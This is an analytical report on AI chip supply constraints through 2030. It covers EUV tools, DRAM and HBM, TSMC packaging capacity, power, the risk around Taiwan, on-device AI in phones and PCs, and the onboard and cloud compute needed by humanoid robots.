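More money would do little to shorten construction time. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and even for its EUV tools, according to Epoch AI. Such a deal can secure a customer a larger share of the output, but construction still takes two years. A company also cannot quickly convert a logic or flash-memory factory to DRAM, because each kind of factory needs a different mix of machines.

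### How much packaging TSMC will have

In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the company's CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Reports disagree about how fast it will grow. The higher estimates below come from TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026), which cites Taiwanese press reports, and Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

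| Date | Lower estimate, wafers a month | Higher estimate, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 (Epoch AI's sources) | 130,000 (TecnoAndroid) |
| 2027 | 180,000 by year-end (聯合新聞網) | at least 200,000 (Chen) |
| End of 2028 | 220,000 (聯合新聞網) | 260,000 (TecnoAndroid) |

All of these are analysts' estimates or market rumours. They change often partly because packaging equipment takes only seven to nine months to arrive, so TSMC can still revise its plans for late 2027. In July it had not yet chosen the equipment makers for these orders.

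Other companies will add some capacity. Intel's EMIB-T connects dies through small bridges inside the package's base instead of through a large interposer. Taiwanese analysts expect it to provide the equivalent of 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028. The packaging company ASE may have 45,000 a month by the end of 2027, though the projects 聯合新聞網 lists for it are for server processors and network switches, not accelerators.

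The number of accelerators will grow more slowly than the number of packaging wafers, because packages are getting much larger. Their size is measured in reticles, and one reticle is 858 mm², the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC's largest packages in mass production have interposers of 5.5 reticles, and it plans 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). If the interposers are square, a 300 mm wafer fits nine of today's largest size but only three of the 14-reticle size. Part of that drop is because the larger interposer has about two and a half times the area, and the rest is because more space is wasted around the wafer's edge. TSMC is developing a process called CoPoS that should reduce this waste by using rectangular panels instead of round wafers. It might provide the equivalent of 20,000–30,000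 wafers a month, but analysts aren't sure whether production will start in 2028 or 2029.

If every Rubin needed one of today's largest packages, a gigawatt would take about 39,000 packaging wafers, and TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2028 would be enough for roughly 70 to 80 gigawatts a year. The EUV tools that ASML plans to have delivered by then could support about 150 gigawatts if they all served AI, or about 75 if half did. Packaging could therefore limit output as much as EUV tools in 2029, especially if accelerators move to the larger packages. But TSMC can add packaging capacity much faster than ASML can expand, so packaging is less likely to be the limit in 2030.

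### Ways round the limits

**Older processes.** TSMC's 7 nm lines can print chips with older deep-ultraviolet machines instead of EUV. Patel's interviewer suggested to him that 7 nm wafers might add 50 or 100 gigawatts. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, does about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as a Blackwell B100, though part of that gap comes from chip design rather than the process.

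Patel replied that counting operations understates the gap. A large model runs on many chips (DeepSeek used 160 GPUs to serve one of its models), and data moves at least ten times faster within a chip than between chips. Using weaker chips means more transfers between chips. He says that on two large models, Blackwell outperforms the earlier Hopper generation by about 20 times when each user gets 100 tokens a second, which is much more than the difference in their arithmetic speeds.

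That example partly weakens his argument, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same process generation. Better networking and packaging explain much of the difference between them, and a new 7 nm chip could adopt some of those improvements, as Patel accepts. Memory is a more serious obstacle. Even if 7 nm chips replaced all the leading-edge logic, the DRAM for a gigawatt of Rubin-like capacity would still need about 1.3 EUV tools. Older processes could therefore relieve a shortage of logic wafers, but not the memory shortage.

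Samsung and Intel both have leading-edge factories and could take orders that TSMC can't fill. Samsung already makes a new inference chip for Nvidia. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel has begun selling some laptop processors made with High-NA EUV machines, newer ASML tools that print finer detail. TSMC doesn't plan to use High-NA until 2030 or 2031, so for now Intel isn't competing with TSMC for those machines.

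Using Samsung's and Intel's factories would help most in 2027 and 2028, when cleanroom space and N3 wafers are short. It would help less in 2030, because both companies buy most of their EUV tools from the same ASML production line as TSMC. Terafab, the chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build, would also buy most of its EUV tools from that line.

Accelerators could replace HBM with ordinary DRAM, which provides more memory per wafer but is much slower. Patel says that Anthropic could already offer its Opus model at about half the speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, but that customers with valuable work prefer to pay for speed. If memory stayed scarce enough, some of them would presumably accept the slower service, particularly for overnight jobs.

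3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells within a single die, would increase the number of bits from each EUV pass. Memory makers plan to introduce it at the end of this decade or early in the next, and they would have to refit their factories with a different mix of tools. It is therefore unlikely to add much by 2030.

Patel assumes that human engineers will improve tools and factories at roughly the usual pace, but AI could speed up some of this work. By 2030, it would help most by improving existing equipment, since raising yields and shortening interruptions requires no new construction. If better yields or chip designs cut the EUV passes needed per gigawatt from 2 million to 1.6 million, Patel's ceiling would rise from 200 to 250 gigawatts.

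The physical steps would be harder to shorten with AI. A wafer goes through thousands of processing steps, so each test of a new recipe takes a long time however quickly an AI system proposes the next one. Making mirrors and building cleanrooms involve similar delays. A factory takes two to three years to build, so AI would have to start speeding up construction by about 2028 to affect 2030 output much. Some companies are trying to replace ASML's light source with particle accelerators, but Patel thinks a simple, easily scaled alternative to EUV is very unlikely by 2030. AI could make that estimate too pessimistic, but a new kind of machine would still have to go from a working prototype to mass production, which took ASML five to seven years with EUV.

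### What supply forecasts got right and wrong

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that chip supply in 2030 would let a single developer use 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Epoch started from production of 100,000–330,000 leading-edge wafers a month, growing by 5–20% a year, with about a fifth of them going to data-centre GPUs. It assumed that the developer would own 10–40% of the world's AI chips and use about 80% of its share for training.

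If one lab had 20% of the world's chips and trained on 80% of those, its training run would use 16% of the world total. The projection for a single run therefore implies about 625 million H100-equivalents worldwide, with a range of 125 million to 2.5 billion. The world had about 31 million in mid-2026. To reach those totals by the end of 2030, computing power would have to grow about 2-fold a year for the central estimate, 1.4-fold for the low one and 2.65-fold for the high one. It grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, close to the rate the high estimate requires, but part of that growth came from better chips rather than more of them.

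Epoch AI was right that packaging and HBM would limit production first. It thought logic wafers were unlikely to be the main limit, and its central projection did not include the possibility that Nvidia would outbid Apple for them. But by 2026, AI accounted for more than half of TSMC's N3 output, according to SemiAnalysis.

TSMC's own plans were also too low. In 2024 it planned to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, which would take it from 14,000–15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 60,000 at the end of 2026. Current estimates for the end of 2026 are 90,000 to 130,000, at least 50% more than planned. Patel's March assumption about ASML was too low as well.

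These forecasts relied on companies' announced plans, which the companies raised when orders kept coming. The same could happen with EUV tools and packaging before 2030. Memory makers, however, built nothing for years, and no later change of plan could quickly make up for that. The factories that chipmakers begin by early 2028 will matter most for output in 2030.

### Power, China and Taiwan

Epoch AI expected electricity to limit AI before chips did. In 2024 it projected that AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 gigawatts available by 2030. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Patel estimates that the United States is adding about 20 gigawatts in 2026 alone. If he is right, the country should pass 30 gigawatts around the end of this year, four years earlier than projected.

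Patel thinks power will remain easier to expand than chip production because there are many ways to generate it. The three main makers of large gas turbines can supply about 60 gigawatts a year, and data centres can also use ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. These alternatives can cost more than twice as much per kilowatt, but doubling the price of power would add only about ten cents an hour to the cost of running an H100. Generating power on site also avoids the wait for a grid connection, which averaged about five years in the United States when Epoch AI wrote.

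Labour could be harder to find. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas has employed about 5,000 people, and at that rate 100 gigawatts would need more than 400,000. Factory-built sections should reduce that number. Patel's argument that chips are the tighter limit looks strong for 90 to 120 gigawatts a year, but it is much less certain at 200 gigawatts a year, or 240 to 260 with cooling and losses.

Chinese factories would add to a total based on TSMC's capacity, but for now they would add little. About 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China's 7 nm factories still depend on ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, which China can buy within export-control limits. Patel expects China to have working EUV tools of its own by 2030 but not to mass-produce them by then, so its output is more likely to change the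 world total in the 2030s.

A war or blockade around Taiwan would affect chip output far more than any of the assumptions in the EUV calculation. Patel estimates that without Taiwan, Samsung and Intel could supply perhaps 10 to 20 gigawatts of new AI hardware a year, less than the world is installing now. That number is a quick guess from an interview, but the world clearly depends on Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona factory makes advanced chips, yet the company still flies the wafers to Taiwan for packaging. Evacuating TSMC's engineers would save their knowledge, but they would need years to rebuild the factories elsewhere, with tools that themselves contain Taiwanese chips. Chipmakers are not quickly shifting new equipment away from Taiwan either. It accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 13% for the United States.

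## Phones, PCs and other devices that run AI locally

If factories can't make enough accelerators for data centres, phones and PCs could run some of the AI work instead. *Sustainability Is Not Linear (2026)*, a study of language models on a Samsung phone, lists lower cloud costs and less server energy among the possible benefits. But a device that runs AI well needs more memory and a better chip than one that doesn't, so local AI also adds to demand for both. Whether it raises or lowers total demand depends on how much extra hardware each device needs and how much data-centre work it replaces.

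### What an AI phone and an AI PC contain

The AI processor in a phone or PC is usually a neural processing unit (NPU), a block on the main chip that does neural-network arithmetic using little power. A phone's GPU can do the same work, but this may slow the graphics, so most commercial systems use the NPU, according to *EnerInfer* (2026). To carry Microsoft's Copilot+ label, a PC needs 16 GB of memory and an NPU that does at least 40 trillion operations a second.

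Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested a range of hardware, from an iPhone to data-centre GPUs.

| Device | Memory | Memory speed | Rated operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | 35 trillion |
| Mac Studio (M4 Max) | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 38 trillion on its NPU |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | about 2,000 trillion |

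Judged only by rated speed, phones appear to be a large reserve of computing power. An H100 has the same rated speed as an H200, so 57 of these iPhones match one H100. A billion of them would match about 18 million H100s, or more than half the computing power of all AI chips in mid-2026.

Apple doesn't publish the size of its chips, but high-end phone chips are typically about 100 mm². A wafer holds about 640 such dies, and about 590 of them work at a defect rate that leaves 70% of 400 mm² dies usable. A million of these chips therefore take about 1,700 wafers. The NPU is only part of each chip, worth a few dollars to tens of dollars according to the consulting firm Deloitte. But adding 10 mm² of AI circuits to 300 million phones would take about 60,000 more wafers, roughly what a million two-die accelerators need.

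### How much memory local models take

A local model has to stay in memory all the time if it is to respond quickly. The memory it needs is the number of parameters (the values it learned in training) times the bytes per parameter, plus working memory for the text it is handling. Phones usually store each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte. With 1 GB of working memory, a model with 4 billion parameters needs

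4 billion × 0.5 bytes + 1 GB = 3 GB

Phone makers produced 1.25 billion phones in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Global Smartphone Production*. Putting this model in every one would take 3.75 exabytes of DRAM. World DRAM output in 2026 is about 40 exabytes, according to a Taiwanese newspaper estimate in TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025), so the models would occupy about 9% of it.

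Real models can be larger. The two versions of Google's Gemini Nano 4 take up 4.2 and 5.9 GB, according to Android Authority's *Why I’d never buy an Android phone with 8GB RAM in 2026*. At 5.9 GB, the share rises to 18%.

The 40-exabyte total may be too low. Morgan Stanley's figures in The Tribune imply a supply of about 58 exabytes in 2027, and Chiam and colleagues' scenarios imply demand of about 49 exabytes in 2026. If the total is 50 exabytes, the share falls from 9% to 7.5%.

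Only part of these percentages is extra demand, because phones had memory before they had AI. The average phone had 8.4 GB in December 2025, according to Counterpoint figures in MacTech's *Apple’s average smartphone DRAM reached almost 10GB in December 2025* (2026). TrendForce expects an average of 8.5 GB in 2026, according to ETN's *DRAM-muistien kallistuminen uhkaa tekoälyä älypuhelimissa*. But Google's and Apple's newest local features need 12 GB. Raising the average to 12 GB in the 1.09 billion phones that IDC expects in 2026 would take another 3.8 exabytes, or 8–10% of world output. *Forecast* (Pant, 2026), a summary of Gartner research, puts the 2026 DRAM shortfall at 6.3%, so the upgrade would more than double the shortfall.

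So far, phone makers have mostly not made that upgrade. ETN reports that 12 GB is becoming standard in premium phones, but that mid-range models are going back to 8 GB and the cheapest often have 4 GB. Apple is the main exception. The average memory in its phones rose by 2.2 GB in 2025, which Counterpoint links to plans for running large models locally. If Apple sells about 240 million iPhones a year, that increase used about half an exabyte of memory, or just over 1% of world output. For now, local AI is held back by the memory shortage more than it contributes to it.

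At 8.5 GB per phone and an assumed 16 GB per PC, this year's phones and PCs need about 13 exabytes of DRAM, or about 27% of a 50-exabyte total. This supports the 28% share that Chiam and colleagues' scenarios imply for consumer devices rather than Patel's higher figure.

### What local models can answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models, each of which uses at most 20 billion parameters per token, on about a million questions. Half the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems. A model passed a reasoning problem if it matched the known answer, and passed a chat question if an AI judge rated its response at least as good as that of a much larger model, Qwen3-235B.

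At least one of the local models succeeded on 88.7% of the questions. This is the study's best-known result, but achieving it in practice would require always picking the right model in advance. This measure also favours larger groups of models. On the reasoning problems, the local group beat a group of leading cloud models, largely because it had over 20 models and the cloud group had three.

The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.3%. Its 120 billion parameters take about 60 GB at 4 bits each, as much memory as seven average phones combined, so the researchers ran it on a 128 GB Mac. A 4-billion-parameter model got 38% right on an iPhone 16 Pro, taking 37 seconds per question, and 44.5% right on the Mac, taking 3.5 seconds.

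Local models have improved quickly since 2023, when the best one succeeded on only 23.2% of the questions. However, that model fitted into 24 GB of memory, so part of the progress came from machines with much more. The researchers list rising DRAM prices as a risk to further progress.

The tests also used Qwen3-235B as both the judge and the source of the reference answers for chat. They covered only questions that need a single reply, not the longer tasks people give to agents. On a set of these longer tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded about 28% of the time on the Mac and 30% on a server with eight H100s, but the Mac took ten times as long and used nearly three times the energy. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon and Narayan, 2026), a later review of their own work, says local models can now handle nearly all chat and simple look-ups, while coding and web-browsing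 agents still do better in the cloud.

Splitting a task between local and cloud models may work better than choosing one. In the Minions system, a cloud model divides questions about long documents into small jobs, local models do the jobs, and the cloud model combines the results. This achieved 97.9% of the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 cloud model, at less than a fifth of the cost.

### Why a shared chip does more work

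To generate one token, a chip has to read every parameter it uses from memory. An iPhone that reads 60 GB a second can read a 2 GB model 30 times a second, so it can generate at most 30 tokens a second, however fast its NPU is. A server gets round this limit by batching, which means answering many people at once, so that it reads each parameter once and uses it for everyone's next token.

A phone gets a similar benefit when it reads a prompt, because it has all the words at the start and can process many of them together. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026), a phone's NPU running a 1-billion-parameter model read around 2,000 tokens a second but wrote about 25. Writing a token took about 70 times as much energy as reading one.

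Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured how batching affects Nvidia's B200. When the GPU ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 questions at a time instead of one, the energy per question fell from 6,449 to 548 joules, while the GPU's power rose from 255 to 883 watts. These figures mean that the chip answered about 41 times as many questions per second, while each person waited only about 1.6 times as long.

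Batching is even more valuable for many current models. A mixture-of-experts model, such as GPT-OSS-120B, uses only a small part of its parameters for each token but must keep all of them in memory. Saad-Falcon and Narayan point out that this suits a busy server, where different users need different parts, better than a personal device, where most of the parameters sit unused.

Chips in personal devices are also idle most of the time. Someone who asks an iPhone 20 questions a day, at 37 seconds each, keeps its NPU busy for 12 minutes, or less than 1% of the day. A shared server might be in use 80% of the time, or about 90 times as much.

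A wafer yields about 590 phone chips, which together can read 35,000 GB a second from their memory. The same wafer could instead yield about 32 dies the size of an H200's, which together can read 154,000 GB a second, about four times as much. As a rough estimate, multiplying this ratio by 41 for batching and 90 for idle time gives the data-centre wafer an advantage of more than 10,000 times. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on the assumed 20 questions a day, but no plausible improvement in phone chips would remove so large an advantage.

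Energy use differs much less, because an idle chip draws little power. In *The Battery Price of edge AI*, Guégain and Coignion (2026) ran 18 versions of small models on two phones and on a server with an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. With batching, the server used on average 48% less energy per token than an iPhone 14 and 65% less than a Google Pixel 8. Without batching, it used more energy than either phone.

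*Intelligence per Watt* also simulated a system that sends easy questions to small models on Macs and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. Even when it misjudged a fifth of the questions, the system used 64% less energy than sending everything to the large model. But most of the saving came from using smaller models, as the paper acknowledges. Given the measurements above, a cloud company could probably save more energy by running those small models on its own servers.

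### Whether spare phone capacity is free

The wafer comparison counts the whole phone chip as AI hardware, which overstates the wafers needed to run AI on phones. People buy phones for calls, photos and apps, and the chip would exist even if it never ran a language model. Using it for AI when it would otherwise be idle therefore requires almost no extra wafers, whereas every extra data-centre GPU needs new ones. This argument seems right for short questions to a model that fits in the phone's existing memory.

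Running AI on a phone works less well for heavy use because it drains the battery and wears it out. Writing a token with the 1-billion-parameter model took about 0.3 joules on the NPU. At 25 tokens a second, an agent that wrote a million tokens a day would run for about 11 hours and use over six full charges of a battery like the iPhone 14's. If a phone battery lasts 1,000 charges, as Guégain and Coignion assume, the agent would wear it out in about five months.

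Battery wear also explains most of their estimate that a token generated on a phone causes five to seven times the greenhouse-gas emissions of one from a batched server. They assume that people replace the phone when its battery wears out, so they assign each token a share of the emissions from making the phone. If the owner would have replaced the phone at the same time anyway, only the electricity counts. With their figures for charging losses and data-centre overheads, a token then causes about 1.4 times the server's emissions on the iPhone and about twice the server's emissions on the Pixel.

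The argument fails most clearly for memory, because AI features give phone makers a reason to put more of it in each phone. The 42,000 H100s estimated earlier for a billion light users of a small model contain 3.4 million GB of HBM, which takes as much wafer area as about 10 million GB of ordinary DRAM. Even with another 500 GB of ordinary memory per GPU, the total is equivalent to only about 31 million GB of ordinary DRAM. Raising this year's phones to an average of 12 GB would take an extra 3.8 billion GB, over 100 times as much.

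Phone owners would also use the extra memory for other things, and data centres would need more GPUs at busy hours than the estimate assumes. But usage would have to be over 100 times higher before the DRAM saved in data centres matched the DRAM added to phones. At today's memory prices, buying phones with more memory to run chatbots is a poor way to relieve a chip shortage. Smaller models that fit into 8 GB phones could relieve data centres without the extra memory, although they would take over the work that needs the fewest accelerators.

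### Deloitte's prediction

Deloitte predicted that almost all AI computing in 2026 would happen in large data centres or on expensive servers on companies' own premises. It expected inference to make up about two-thirds of AI computing, up from half in 2025. Newer models reason at length before answering, which Deloitte said could take over 100 times as much computing as a simple reply. It therefore disagreed with people who thought the shift to inference would move work to cheap chips in phones and PCs. It considered NPUs powerful enough only for quick tasks such as summarising an email.

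The 100-fold figure comes from Nvidia, which benefits if people believe AI needs more hardware. Suppose devices answer 90% of questions and data centres answer the other 10%, which are hard. If a hard question takes 100 times as much computing as an easy one, data centres still do 92% of the computing. If it takes only ten times as much, they do 53%. Data centres therefore do "almost all" of the computing only if the multiplier is near Nvidia's or devices answer far fewer than 90% of questions. The second condition probably holds, since the iPhone in *Intelligence per Watt* answered only 38% correctly. Agents also widen the gap between easy and hard requests.

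Deloitte's view of NPUs applies better to phones than to the best PCs. Deloitte was unsure how well OpenAI's new open models would run on PCs, but one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, was later the best local model in tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. Few people own a PC with enough memory to run it, however, and expensive DRAM will keep that number low.

Deloitte's forecast of $400–450 billion of investment in AI data centres in 2026 was too low. The four largest cloud companies alone now plan to spend far more than that, though some of their spending is for other purposes. In a later analysis, Deloitte raised its estimate for the largest cloud companies to over $1 trillion. That much spending makes a large move to devices in 2026 even less likely. A direct test would compare the number of tokens generated on phones and PCs with the number generated in data centres, but neither Apple nor Google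 publishes the device figures.

There are hardly any figures for smaller devices. Deloitte expected AI chips for robots, drones and self-driving cars to bring in under $5 billion in 2026, compared with $200 billion or more for the most advanced data-centre chips. Saad-Falcon and colleagues mention PicoClaw, an agent program that runs in under 10 MB of memory on a $10 computer. Even a 1-billion-parameter model needs 500 MB at 4 bits per parameter, so the language model behind such an agent has to run elsewhere. A cheap camera or sensor built this way would use almost no scarce hardware itself, but it could send work to a data centre all day.

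## Humanoid robots: chips per robot and robots per year

Like a phone, a humanoid robot can send some of its AI work to a data centre. But it needs its own chips to keep its balance and adjust its grip, because it can't wait for a distant computer to respond. The total demand for chips and memory is the amount in each robot multiplied by the number of robots built. The amount per robot is fairly well known, but estimates of how many robots factories could be building each year within the next several years range from half a million to a billion.

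### What a robot carries

The best-documented robot computer is Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which has a 400 mm² chip, 128 GB of LPDDR memory and a power draw of 40 to 130 watts. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) lists a smaller version with 64 GB that draws at most 70 watts. Nvidia advertises 7.5 times the AI performance of Thor's predecessor, Orin, but when the company tested both with GR00T N1.5, its AI model for robots, Thor was 2.7 times as fast.

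A humanoid's battery rules out a much more powerful chip. Chiam and colleagues say that the battery stores about 2 kilowatt-hours and that the robot uses a few hundred watts in normal motion. A Blackwell GPU would drain the battery in about an hour and a half even if the robot stood still, and the robot would also have to carry liquid cooling.

Most of the leading AI models for robots have 5 to 14 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter they take up 2.5 to 7 GB of Thor's 128 GB of memory. A model that filled the memory would be too slow to control fast movement, because Thor reads 273 GB a second and the model could produce an answer only about twice a second. The extra space is useful for slower work, such as a larger model that plans tasks, or for running several models together.

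Memory per robot could therefore rise or fall. Memory in the top Jetson computers has risen from 32 GB to 64 GB to 128 GB over three generations, and Chiam and colleagues expect the next generation to have more. But Nvidia now also sells the 32 GB version mentioned earlier, which would be enough for most current robot models.

High memory prices matter less to robot makers than to phone makers. At the price Patel gave for iPhone memory in March, 128 GB of memory would cost about $1,600, compared with about $530 before the shortage. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, so the increase adds less than 4% to the parts cost of even the cheapest.

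The Chinese company PrimeBOT sells small consumer robots from about $3,000, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Thor's developer kit alone costs $3,499, according to Futurum Group's *Is NVIDIA's Jetson Thor the New Brain for General Robotics?* (2025). Robots this cheap must use much simpler computers, so assuming one Thor per robot overstates what today's robots need.

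### Slow planning and fast movement

Many robot systems have a planning layer that uses the scene to plan what the robot does, a few times a second, and an action layer that turns the latest plan into motor commands, hundreds of times a second. The planning layer can run in a data centre because the action layer can keep following the old plan for a moment if a new one arrives late. The action layer has to run on the robot because motor commands can't be delayed in the same way.

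Patel gives the example of a robot picking up a pair of headphones. A large model in the cloud could recognise the brand and send the robot information about their weight and softness, and a smaller model on the robot would control the grip.

Companies differ in how much computing they move off the robot. Figure, an American robot maker, runs its Helix model entirely on the robot. Physical Intelligence runs its 5-billion-parameter π0.7 on an H100 outside the robot. Nvidia's 14-billion-parameter DreamZero needed two data-centre GPUs to control one robot in real time.

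Smaller models often don't need a data centre. Nvidia reports that a two-armed robot from Franka Robotics ran GR00T N1.6 entirely onboard. It also reports that SONIC, a humanoid controller, updates its commands 50 times a second and runs its movement planner on the older Orin. A 3-billion-parameter model in *LAP* (2026) controlled real robots from a single Nvidia RTX 4090 desktop graphics card. On the same kind of card, the humanoid model in *Z-sight* (2026) took about 115 milliseconds to plan its next 30 steps.

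Offloading also depends on a good wireless connection. A robot has to upload a lot of video and download very little, whereas phone chips are designed mainly for fast downloads. A robot that walks from one Wi-Fi access point to the next may lose contact for long enough to miss a plan, so it needs a simple controller on board. Chiam and colleagues expect it to carry a 20–30 watt computer even when a data centre does the planning. Offloading therefore removes the need for most of a Thor's computing capacity.

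### Seven robots on one GPU

In September 2026, Chiam and colleagues tested how many robots one data-centre GPU could serve. They used DreamZero, a model that Ye, Ge and colleagues built from a video generator (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026). DreamZero predicts both a short video of what should happen next and the movements that would make it happen. It starts from random noise and refines the result in several rounds, called denoising steps, each of which is a full pass through the model.

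This takes a lot of computing. The first version took 5.7 seconds on one GPU to plan 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues cut the planning time to about 150 milliseconds by splitting the work between two GPUs, reusing earlier results, storing numbers in fewer bits and reducing the denoising steps from 16 to one.

Chiam and colleagues ran the model on a B300, which served the robots one at a time. Batching, which makes chatbots much cheaper to run, didn't help, because planning for one robot already kept the chip's arithmetic units busy. (Patel had argued in March that robots should use the cloud partly because it can batch.) Each robot had to receive its next plan before its current 1.6 seconds of movement ran out. The GPU could handle at most seven robots. With seven, 99% of plans arrived within 1.16 seconds and no robot ran out of instructions.

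They also found that sharing a GPU takes less silicon per robot than putting a Thor in every robot when each GPU serves more than about seven robots, and less memory when it serves more than about five. Wafer counts are consistent with the silicon figure. A million accelerators with two large dies each need about 63,000 wafers, and a million Thors need about 10,000, so a shared GPU has to serve at least six or seven robots before it uses less silicon than separate Thors.

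Sharing one GPU among seven robots therefore saves almost no silicon. It may not save memory either. A B300's 288 GB of HBM takes about as much wafer area as 860 GB of ordinary DRAM, which is nearly as much as seven Thors have. This excludes the server's other memory and any memory still needed in the robots.

The test also made three assumptions that favour sharing:

- **One denoising step.** In Ye and colleagues' tests, cutting four steps to one lowered the robot's average task progress from 83% to 52%. Retraining the model for single-step use brought it back to 74%. Chiam and colleagues used one step without the retraining, and did not test how well the robots would do their tasks. Four steps take more than twice as long, so a GPU that used them could serve only about three robots.
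- **A relaxed deadline.** A robot that gets its plan after 1.16 seconds keeps moving, but it is acting on an old view of the room. Ye and colleagues aimed for under 200 milliseconds so that the robot could react smoothly. That leaves almost no time for queueing, and one GPU could probably serve only one or two robots.
- **A 10-millisecond network delay.** This means the GPU is in or near the same building as the robots. A longer but steady delay would still fit within the 1.6 seconds, so sudden interruptions are a bigger danger than distance.

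However, this comparison understates the benefit of sharing, because robots that share a GPU get a much larger model for about the same amount of silicon. Thor couldn't run DreamZero in real time. Chiam and colleagues estimate that the two GPUs Ye and colleagues used have about 20 times Thor's computing power. A GPU could also serve more than seven robots if some were always charging or off duty, though robots in the same building are likely to be busy at the same times.

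Smaller models that output movements without generating video are much easier to share between robots because they benefit from batching, but they can also already run on the robot itself.

The rental cost looks manageable. At $10 billion a year per gigawatt, a Blackwell GPU costs about $3 an hour, or a little over 40 cents per robot if seven share it. A Thor bought at the developer-kit price and used constantly for three years costs about 13 cents an hour. For a robot that does useful work, a better model could easily be worth the extra 30 cents an hour.

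Sharing GPUs does shift demand towards scarcer parts. If three million robots shared B300s at seven robots per GPU, they would need about 430,000 GPUs, which would draw roughly a gigawatt and require HBM and CoWoS packaging that Thors don't use. As long as HBM limits accelerator production, the industry may find it easier to put a chip in each robot, even where that takes more silicon.

### How many humanoids companies build now

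Research firms' counts of humanoid robots differ. For 2025, Counterpoint Research put installations at 16,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), while Omdia put shipments at about 13,000 (TechNode, *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says*, 2026). For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports three counts: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, over 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers.

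Counterpoint reports that over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months (IT之家, *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026). That suggests a full-year total of about 60,000, which matches Smart Analytics Global's forecast. China's government expects the country alone to make more than 100,000. Small consumer robots may explain part of the gap. PrimeBOT says it made 5,000 robots in two weeks this autumn, a rate of 130,000 a year, and a research firm that counts those as humanoids will get a much higher total.

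Even 60,000 would be almost four times the 2025 figure. At one Thor each, these robots would need only about 600 wafers.

Over 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or collecting training data, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%. Much of the third quarter's growth came from robots that greet and guide visitors in places like theme parks and shops. Counterpoint had earlier forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of humanoids in 2027. That now looks unlikely because most factory projects are still trials.

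Large robot orders can also be a misleading guide to demand for advanced chips. Toyota may need around 400,000 robots from 2028, but most would be conventional industrial machines, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). Machines that repeat programmed movements have worked for decades with small embedded chips, so they add little to that demand.

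### Software, data and training

Humanoids sell mainly as performers and research tools because their software isn't reliable enough for much else. Epoch AI considers the main problem to be poor transfer, meaning that robots need a lot of retraining to handle new objects, places and tasks. Robots are also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a robot that works 20 hours a day can make up for some of that.

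DreamZero improves on earlier models but still falls well short of completing unfamiliar tasks. On average, it got 39.5% of the way through ten kinds of task that were missing from its training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. The best earlier model averaged 16.3%.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* blames a lack of data. Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, and nothing comparable exists for physical movement. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that video can partly fill the gap. Their model, DreamZero, learned general physics from ordinary video and needed only about 500 hours of recordings of people operating the robot. It then adapted to a different robot with 30 minutes of new data. If this approach keeps working, the data shortage could ease much faster than the cost of collecting robot recordings would suggest.

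Training robot models takes very little of the world's computing. Epoch AI finds that the largest robot models for handling objects typically take about 1% as much computing to train as leading models in other fields. It estimates that training Figure's Helix model, from early 2025, took 8.8 × 10²² operations, less than a five-thousandth of what Grok 4 used later that year.

Academic projects are smaller still. Training the model in *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) took about 96 hours on 64 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, or roughly 6,100 chip-hours. At the $2.40 an hour that some AI companies pay for an H100, that would cost around $15,000. Training each model in *LAP* took about 50 hours on 64 Google TPUs, though all the large training experiments together took over 4,000 hours on the same 64 chips.

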